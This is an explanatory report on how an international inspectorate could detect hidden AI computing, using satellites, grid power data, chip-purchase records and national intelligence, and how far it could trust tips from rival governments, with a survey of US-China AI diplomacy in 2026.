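# Rival intelligence and AI inspections: who could detect hidden AI computing, and whose tips inspectors could believe

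## Hidden computing, inspectors and tips

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Researchers and United Nations advisers now discuss verification for artificial intelligence, particularly "frontier" AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. No agreement between states limits frontier AI yet. An AI inspectorate, run by two countries or many, would check compliance with such an agreement.

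Inspectors would do most of their work at sites that a state has reported. But a government could obey the rules at every data center on its list and break them at one it left off. Finding that one takes satellites, intercepted messages, agents or close monitoring of the chip trade. The governments best equipped for this are probably those of the United States and China. They also have the most to gain from cheating, because they have the largest AI programs, and each is the most likely to accuse the other. So the inspectors' best leads could come from a government with a stake in the result.

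### Why the proposals regulate chips

Examining a model's inner workings would be the ideal way for an inspector to check whether it is dangerous, but the techniques for doing so ("interpretability") aren't good enough yet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, rates them as inadequate for proving claims to another party. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

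Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is easier to control because it comes from specialized chips, which are physical objects. The Board gives five reasons for starting with compute. First, frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a million times. Second, chips in those quantities sit in large clusters and data centers, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Third, a chip is in only one place at a time, so a government can withhold it, whereas code can be copied at no cost. Fourth, inspectors can count compute, often in H100-equivalents (the power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Fifth, very few firms are essential to making the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, which makes Taiwan a "supplier state", a country whose firms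 make something essential to AI chips. The Netherlands is also a supplier state.

The point about monitoring deserves some suspicion because it compares chips with algorithms, which are harder to find than almost anything else. That comparison doesn't establish whether outsiders would spot a data center that a government is trying to hide, which depends a lot on the size of the site and on who is looking.

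Chips are also only a proxy for the dangers people worry about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the American research organization RAND, that inspectors might confirm that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train without establishing whether that limit keeps anyone safe. Their paper covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Smaller projects would fall outside the rules.

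In the simplest scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses, a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computing power confirms the notice before switching anything on. This is sensible for a commercial cloud but does very little about a state that owns the data center, employs the developers and decides not to notify anyone.

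### Correct lists and complete lists

Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two jobs. The first is to check the uses of compute that a state has declared, confirming that the models and their outputs were produced as the state claims and have the properties the rules require. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, which means accounting for everything that known data centers do and making sure that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

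Nuclear inspectors have a pair of words for this. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. "Undeclared compute" is what an incomplete declaration leaves out: AI chips or data centers that a state should have reported and did not. (Other writers call it covert or dark compute.)

Completeness is harder to check, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state declares 100 data centers and lies about what goes on in five of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five, and more visits would raise that chance. If the state instead told the truth about all 100 but secretly built another, inspectors would not find it by visiting the declared sites, even if they visited all of them.

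Inspectors therefore have to search off the list, and how much they learn from finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden site. Suppose they initially believe the state has a hidden site with probability *p*, and their search would detect a real one with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the probability that the site exists drops to *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If *p* is 20%, a search that catches nine sites in ten lowers it to about 2%, while one that catches one in ten lowers it only to 18%. An inspectorate that relies on another government's intelligence may not know *d*, since governments don't advertise how good their satellites are. It would then struggle to interpret that government's silence, and would find its accusations even harder to interpret.

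Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three involve hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three involve people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They make the strong claim that any one layer, once fully built, could verify compliance by itself, hidden sites included. But they also expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until much more research is done. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely on the prospects for verification hardware between states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Someone would also have to know where the chips are before attaching a tap or a power meter. For an agreement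 in the next few years, finding hidden sites would therefore fall mostly to the people-based layers, supplemented by satellite pictures and open sources.

### What counts as a tip

A tip is information a state gives an inspectorate that suggests another party is breaking the agreement. For example, country A might tell the inspectors that country B is running 20,000 H100-equivalents in a disused aluminum smelter. Much of what A knows may come from its "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own satellites, signal interception and other remote collection. A will usually share its conclusion, perhaps with a photograph, without revealing how it reached it.

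B's declaration describes its own computing and gives addresses, so inspectors can go and count what is there. B is accountable for what it declares, because a false entry can be a breach of the agreement, and so can refusing to let inspectors check. A has no such obligation when it gives a tip, unless the agreement includes one.

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge, such as an engineer who works in the smelter. Inspectors can ask the engineer what the cooling pipes look like and come back next week with more questions. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programs because they are simple and have precedents, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A whistleblower can also be the source of an intelligence tip. If the engineer talks to A's intelligence service instead of the inspectorate, the inspectors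 receive the same facts as a tip, but they don't know who the engineer is and can't ask questions.

If A accuses B publicly, A stakes some of its reputation on being right, other governments take sides, and B is warned to remove the hidden computers from the smelter. A tip to inspectors can stay confidential, which preserves surprise. It also lets A drop the matter with little damage to its reputation if inspectors find only an ordinary smelter.

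Baker and colleagues list as one drawback of national intelligence that it is "harder for third parties to verify". An inspectorate is such a third party, so it would want corroboration, meaning supporting evidence from a different source. A second photograph from A's satellites would add only limited support, because A chose that photograph too.

### The dependence argument

The worry about rival intelligence can be put as an argument with four premises:

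1. Someone outside the cheating state has to find undeclared compute, because that state won't report it.
2. Few states are able to find it.
3. Those states are rivals of the state they would accuse, and have reasons to mislead.
4. The inspectorate has no sources of its own.

The inspectorate must therefore rely on an interested party. None of the premises behind this conclusion is obviously false, but each is weaker than it looks in a list. Later sections test them individually.

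The claim that discovery has to come from outside is a little too strong, because of the engineer in the smelter. But no inspectorate could count on such an engineer, especially not in a state that watches its engineers closely.

The few states that could detect hidden AI computing also differ in what they can learn. Supplier states and chip companies know things about where chips went that satellites can't show. The United States and China may also differ in how much they can see of each other. An intelligence asymmetry is a lasting difference between states in what they can find out about one another, and it would matter even if every tip were honest. If American agencies could see far into China and Chinese agencies could see less of the United States, most tips would be about China, and an agreement with equal rules would in practice constrain China more.

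A government could have several reasons to mislead inspectors. A false or inflated tip could send them into a rival's most sensitive building, help to justify restrictions on the rival's chip supply, or draw attention away from the accuser's own breach. A government might also withhold a true tip to protect an agent. Good faith is hard to assume at present. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks under way amid mutual mistrust, fierce competition over models and accusations of AI theft. The talks themselves may also serve intelligence purposes. Former US officials argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. But a motive to mislead does not prove that a tip is false,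 and a government also has reason to be accurate if it wants the agreement to last or expects inspectors to check its tips.

Unlike the other problems, the lack of independent sources is partly a choice, because whoever drafts the agreement decides whether the inspectorate can buy satellite images, hire analysts or collect trade records.

Relying on a rival to learn where to look is much less serious than relying on it to learn what is there. If inspectors can get into the smelter quickly, they can see for themselves whether it holds chips, and A's motives don't matter very much. Dependence on A becomes a problem when B refuses entry, or when inspectors find an empty hall with a suspiciously large power connection, because they then have to weigh A's word against B's denial.

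### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are far from having to settle any of this. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

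The White House announced two results on AI from Xi's state visit to Washington later that month: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", super intelligence being Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed the same two and described the dialogue as a place to exchange views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, said it ended without a formal AI agreement.

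Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

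BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC in Shenzhen on November 19 that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. It also reports that he opposed strong regulation the same day. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two men's positions. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged coordination on safety risks and on keeping AI under human control, and does not mention guardrails.

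A day later, Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not include this understanding. By November 28, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

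Neither summit created inspections. The two governments have no list of chips to declare and no body that could receive a tip. The incident channel could presumably carry an accusation only from one government to the other, with no third party to check it. More ambitious proposals include a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and a British "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. As of December 5, the US and China do not appear to have met again on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the known unfinished business is tariffs.

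## What hidden AI computing gives away, and who can see it

A hidden AI data center still needs a building, cooling, electricity, chips, a network connection and staff. Each of these leaves signs, but some signs are visible to more people than others. Anyone can buy a satellite photograph. Only power companies, and the government that regulates them, can read every electricity meter in a country. Recruiting an engineer as a spy usually takes an intelligence service. The smallest detectable site therefore depends a lot on who is looking, which is easy to forget when a paper gives a single detection threshold.

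### Buildings and cooling

AI chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and the machinery that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognize AI data centers in commercial satellite images by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three.

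The analysts then count and measure the fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity, which the analysts use to estimate the computers' power use and the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. The analysts expect about 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. They got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

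The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equal to about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* judges that one building there is running, partly because some of its fans were turning in the satellite image.

Satellite images are also useful for checking an owner's claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August.

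That developer wanted people to know about its data center. An unannounced one is much harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists considers commercial imagery poorly suited to the task because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI finds most of the sites it studies through news, company statements and other databases, then examines the imagery. It warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW.

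*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That percentage seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. It is now out of date, since Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of global AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Neither figure is the probability of detecting a hidden site, because Epoch AI gave priority to the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and their owners were mostly not hiding them. Epoch AI also wasn't trying to search whole countries, so a government that did might find more.

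Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which each detection method stops working. They conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and might fail below that, mostly because of the cooling. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need a large cooling plant that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

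The direct evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one data-center classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which caught every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the classifier could have started to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range in which the sample had no facilities. A searcher would also need to know how often the classifier raises false alarms, because a country has many industrial buildings. The threshold also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

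A threshold in megawatts also means different amounts of computing in different countries. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. The Huawei site gets about 480. At those rates, 10 MW would run almost 12,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis and fewer than 5,000 in Inner Mongolia, so a hidden site using Huawei chips would become visible with less than half as much computing. The amount of computing that fits under the threshold also grows over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, 10 MW would support about four times as much computing as it does now.

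The best time to look is during construction, when land is being cleared and heavy equipment arrives. This holds even for data centers on the seabed, which some writers have suggested as a hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think the heat of a running underwater site would rarely show at the surface. But installing one would take specialized shipyards and cable-laying ships. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and commercial ships carry transponders that make them trackable. Teague and colleagues think underground or disguised sites on land are likelier anyway. They consider underwater sites unlikely because large training runs need constant repairs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s, for example, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.

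Old satellite images are easier to buy than new ones, so an inspectorate could examine construction that happened before the inspectorate was set up. Other sensors help less with the search. Aircraft can capture finer detail but need permission to fly over a site. Vibration sensors have to be placed near the building, so they are more useful for checking a site that inspectors already suspect.

### Electricity

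Electricity can reveal far smaller sites, provided that someone trustworthy reads the meters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, starts with 16 H100s, the most that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unregistered. A server with eight H100s has a rating of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. Real jobs use about 80% of that, so Parshall takes 1 kW per chip and adds 60% for cooling:

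16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

This is about as much power as 20 American households use on average. It stands out if the chips have their own meter, because a training cluster runs around the clock, while most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

Power companies already find hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW. British Columbia's utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from different levels of its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW and that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%.

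If the chips share a meter with a large business, the readings no longer single them out and inspectors have to visit. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 groups of 16 chips, and that some 235,000 American sites are big enough to host one. A random visit would then find a group about once in 1,800 tries. The chance of missing all of them in *n* visits is

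(1 − 130/235,000)^*n*

which falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so this is feasible. The calculation assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

Parshall also considers a run of 10^27 operations completed in two years. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, and Parshall assumes that training uses 40% of this. Over 740 days, the number of chips needed is

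10^27 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 20,000

The imaginary smelter in the previous section held about 20,000 chips. At 1.6 kW each, they would draw about 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity that 32 MW would be a fifth of their load or less, so inspectors would have a short list of sites to check. Parshall adds that satellites readily detect facilities above 10 MW, but takes that figure from Koopmanschap and Barten, so it isn't independent support for their threshold.

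A slow secret run isn't worth starting if a later one, using better chips and methods, would overtake it. Parshall calculates that the longest run worth starting would last 740 days, or about two years, assuming that an agreement has slowed progress. At today's pace, it would last about four and a half months. Finishing 10^27 operations in that time would take more than 100,000 H100s and about 170 MW, which would be much easier to see. But faster progress would also help the cheater by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

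All of this requires grid data, and a cheating government could give inspectors false readings because it owns or regulates the utilities. Parshall limits the conclusion to "the domestic case" in which the measurements are trusted, and leaves out electricity generated off the grid. The paper therefore supports the claim that a government could catch a private company on its own territory, which is useful because an agreement would presumably require each state to police its companies. The paper doesn't show that the United States or China could catch the other's government this way.

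This also explains why Scher and Thiergart say that power use probably wouldn't give away 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 MW, even though Parshall finds sites that draw less than a two-hundredth of that. Scher and Thiergart consider a state hiding its chips from other states, while Parshall considers a state that can read every meter. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that outsiders could obtain grid data through espionage or install measuring devices. If the host let them in, inspectors could put their own meters at substations and check them against customers' readings, because the totals must match after allowing for losses. Even with good data, a steady load of 10 MW could equally come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

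### Chip purchases

Purchase records have no minimum site size, because every chip comes out of a factory and somebody pays for it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. (How far to trust such figures for China is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

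Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very high, since a million H100s would be enough for fifty of Parshall's two-year runs. It's also not a strict one, because knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are. A company known to own a million chips could keep 20,000 of them in a building it has told nobody about, particularly if its government asked it to.

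Scher and Thiergart nevertheless argue that inspectors should focus on tracking chips. They expect developers will be able to spread a training run over many smaller sites, and they think a state could hide a site with 5,000 chips. Most data centers contain no AI chips, so inspecting them all would waste a lot of effort, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track.

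Much of the information about purchases is in ordinary records. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking in customs data for imports far beyond what a region's declared data centers need, and in bank records for unusual purchases of AI hardware. Exporting countries and chip companies hold a lot of this information. But customs records don't cover chips that a country makes and uses at home.

### Network traffic and messages

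During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network. The outside connection carries modest, irregular traffic, such as software updates and copies of the model. They call this outside traffic a weak signal and don't estimate a size at which it fails. If a developer split a training run between several sites, some of the exchange between chips would move to outside lines, where the network's operator or a signals intelligence agency could look for it.

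The size thresholds don't apply to intercepted messages, because an official's message about a hidden site can be equally revealing whether the site has 100 chips or 100,000. Detection this way depends on whether an agency can get the message, and the public knows little about that.

### Staff

Developing a leading model takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed.

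Smaller sites leave fewer public traces and need fewer people, but they still need some. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips requires about one repair visit a year, so a run spread over 130 groups would occupy at least one or two technicians. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment. It is much harder to predict whether any of these people would tell an outsider than to predict how much heat a chip gives off.

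Inspectors can learn from staff through interviews and whistleblower programs, which work best if the host government allows regular meetings. Intelligence services don't need the government's permission. Baker and colleagues expect intelligence work to remain with national agencies, since states would take on a new risk by authorizing an international body to spy on them.

### Which tasks need secret intelligence

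| Sign | Where it weakens | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Below about 100 MW for finding unknown sites; below about 10 MW for recognizing one in an image | Anyone who can buy satellite images |
| Electricity | Below about 26 kW with full, honest meter data; far higher for outsiders | The host government and its utilities; others need access or espionage |
| Chip purchases | No minimum size, but records often give an owner without a location | Chip companies, trading governments and, for large owners, public researchers |
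| Network traffic | No published threshold; weak for a single site | Network operators and signals intelligence agencies |
| Private messages | Does not depend on size | Intelligence services |
| Staff | Depends on how many people know and whether they talk | Inspectors, if the host cooperates; intelligence services, if it doesn't |

An inspectorate could do a good deal without secret intelligence. It could follow the construction of large data centers, estimate their power and number of chips, compare these estimates with what a state has declared, and trace most chips to an owner. If the host cooperated, it could also read meters, interview staff and count chips. These methods would make it hard to build an undisguised 100 MW site unnoticed.

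Secret intelligence matters most when the host doesn't cooperate and the site is small or disguised. Someone then has to pick out one building among thousands, show that several small sites belong to the same project, or discover that the government's meter readings are false. Satellite pictures can support such a finding but probably can't produce it alone. In the smelter example, they might show a large industrial building with a working power connection, but many buildings without chips fit that description. An intercepted message or a person inside would be more likely to provide the reason to suspect this one.

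Intelligence services may not be able to do these things reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what agencies could detect by combining all their methods.

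## What American and Chinese intelligence can reach

Neither the United States nor China publishes what its intelligence agencies can detect, so outsiders have to rely on court cases, leaked documents, officials' speeches and a few well-known disasters. This sample is skewed because it leaves out operations that are still secret, such as an agency reading a laboratory's email. Any comparison of the two countries is therefore mostly inference. It also depends on the target, since a government can be good at tracing chips and bad at learning what a laboratory has trained with them.

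### Following the chips

The United States has its clearest advantage in the chip trade. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, exporters need a license to send them to China, and federal investigators can demand the sellers' records. China has nothing similar for the chips that American companies buy.

One smuggling case suggests how far this advantage goes. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men over a scheme described in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allegedly had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of American servers in 2024 and 2025, then repack servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

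The manufacturer, Super Micro Computer, sent its compliance team to check, and the team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the team counted non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left. At the usual eight chips per server, 2,107 servers would hold about 17,000 chips, nearly as many as in the imaginary smelter.

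The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Just beforehand, a camera recorded Willy Sun, one of the three, helping to move serial-number stickers with a hair dryer. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October. Another defendant has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large. (An AI inspectorate might conclude that it should switch the servers on.)

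American investigators reconstructed all this in detail, but only after the servers had gone. The conspirators discussed in encrypted messages where in China to send them, so American agencies may know some addresses. Those addresses could easily be out of date, because a buyer can move chips again after delivery.

Smugglers have used other routes too. EconoTimes reports that the alleged buyer in a Florida case was a real-estate company that had never completed a property deal. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes shipments worth more than $300 million, and the FBI alleges that the customer was the Chinese government. Of these cases, this is the closest to what an AI inspectorate would worry about, a state secretly acquiring computing power.

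Prosecutors can only charge the smugglers they catch, so their cases can't be used to estimate what share of the trade American agencies can see. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, says the bureau that polices these exports has been underfunded. In November, the Commerce Department announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters. The requirements should produce more records, although smugglers can also lie on license applications.

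Washington also relies on allies. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers had ended up in China. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML also have information about chip production that Washington can get only if they or their governments share it.

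The American advantage is shrinking as China makes more of its own chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia had supplied at least 90% before 2023. Chips that go from Chinese factories to Chinese data centers never pass through American export controls. To keep track of them, the United States would need spies, intercepted messages or good estimates of what Chinese factories can produce.

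### Finding data centers

Both countries have good satellites, though American spy satellites probably take sharper pictures. In 2019, President Trump posted a picture of an Iranian launch site that showed more detail than commercial satellites could provide. But China has more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance, by the US Space Force's count. Its commercial Jilin-1 constellation has over 100 satellites and sells images that show objects less than a meter across.

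The difference in sharpness probably matters little for finding hidden AI computing. Commercial images are already good enough for large sites, and a small site that looks like an ordinary building would still look like one in a sharper image.

Public records favor China much more. An American developer usually needs permits to build and to run backup generators, and neighbors who object can sue. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, took aerial photographs showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. The company had applied for permits for 15. Newspapers covered the finding, so it was available to Chinese analysts.

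Intelligence agencies can also learn from accidents. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, describes a fault in Northern Virginia on July 22 that made data centers switch about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid to backup power. Anyone who reads about the fault can tell that the area's data centers were using at least that much power.

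China is less open than the United States, but public information still reveals many of its data centers. The Washington Times (2025) described a report by two American organizations, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, that gave addresses, operating status and computing capacity for 207 Chinese AI data centers. Nobody outside China can say how many sites the list misses. The Chinese government could also restrict the public information behind such lists, whereas an American president would have trouble silencing every county planning board and local newspaper.

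American openness helps China most with commercial sites, which their owners would probably declare anyway. To hide a data center, the US government could put it on a military base and classify the paperwork. China would then need intercepted messages or someone on the inside, just as the United States does in China.

China might also be able to measure electricity use at a few places inside the United States through Chinese-made equipment. Feith, whose concern is sabotage of the grid, warns about such equipment in American data centers and power systems, and notes that the Chinese manufacturer Deye remotely disabled its own inverters abroad during a commercial dispute in 2024. A device that its maker can switch off remotely can perhaps also report how much electricity passes through it, though this is speculation.

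### Getting inside the laboratories

China has a long public record of hacking American organizations. Lohn cites the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defense contractors more than twenty years ago, the 2009 theft of technology companies' intellectual property, and the later thefts of federal personnel records and of Equifax's data on about half of all Americans. Lohn adds that AI companies are attractive targets with little experience of sophisticated espionage.

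Fewer American operations than Chinese ones are public, perhaps only because fewer victims have published what happened to them. In the best-known American operation, described in documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, got into the internal network of Huawei, which now makes many of China's AI chips.

Insiders are another source of information. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 pages of Google's private material on AI while quietly setting up a company in China. The case shows that one employee could remove a large amount of technical material from a leading AI company. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese intelligence can reach, because Ding apparently wanted the documents for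 a business, and the conviction doesn't establish that any Chinese agency received them.

Chinese intelligence seems to recruit people over the internet. The Star's *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials* (2026) reported on sites aimed at Americans with security clearances. Kommersant's *CNN* (2026), a Russian summary of a CNN investigation, describes fake consulting firms that advertise well-paid work on LinkedIn. Applicants may write reports without knowing who the client is. Current and former FBI officials say that even unclassified reports can reveal weaknesses in American security policy when enough of them are combined. Mass layoffs of government staff have given recruiters more people to approach.

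American agencies can study Chinese models more easily than they can study Chinese laboratories. Chan points out that many Chinese developers let anyone download their models and publish detailed technical reports, while most of the top American models are available only as paid services. An American analyst can therefore run a Chinese model on a private computer and test it for months, but this reveals nothing about models the developer has not released.

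### American spies in China

In 2010, the CIA knew more about the inner workings of the Chinese government than it had for years, because it had recruited people deep inside the bureaucracy. China then killed at least a dozen of these sources by the end of 2012, and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all, according to former officials cited in *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times. *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (Foreign Policy, 2018) reports around 30 executions, including people close to the sources.

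Investigators disagreed bitterly about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, and others thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Some FBI agents blamed sloppy habits, such as taking the same routes to the same meeting places. People who spoke to Foreign Policy thought a breach of the communications system best explained how quickly and accurately China had found the CIA's sources.

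Rebuilding was slow and expensive. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in 2023 that the agency had made progress. *Pentagon looks to build a deep-cover spy program to confront China* (2026), a Washington Post story, reports that Deputy Director Michael Ellis said publicly in September 2026 that the United States was broadening its espionage against China and targeting AI and advanced semiconductor companies. Chinese state media objected loudly, as in Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026). The Post also reported that the Pentagon was planning a network of spies posing as businesspeople, which the Pentagon denies. Former officials told the Post that the CIA's own program of that kind had withered away.

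More effort doesn't guarantee that intelligence agencies will learn more about AI. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former CIA officer Mulligan (2026) argues that the agency's system for telling its officers what to look for is inadequate for AI. An officer might hear someone mention extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, and not realize it was worth reporting. Cameras and AI also make it harder to meet a source unnoticed. Sources can also use AI to invent convincing reports, which could mislead an intelligence service that has no intention of misleading inspectors.

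According to Mulligan, one new opportunity is that some people who work on AI are worried about where it is going and may respond to an appeal about safety when they wouldn't respond to money or to talk of beating China.

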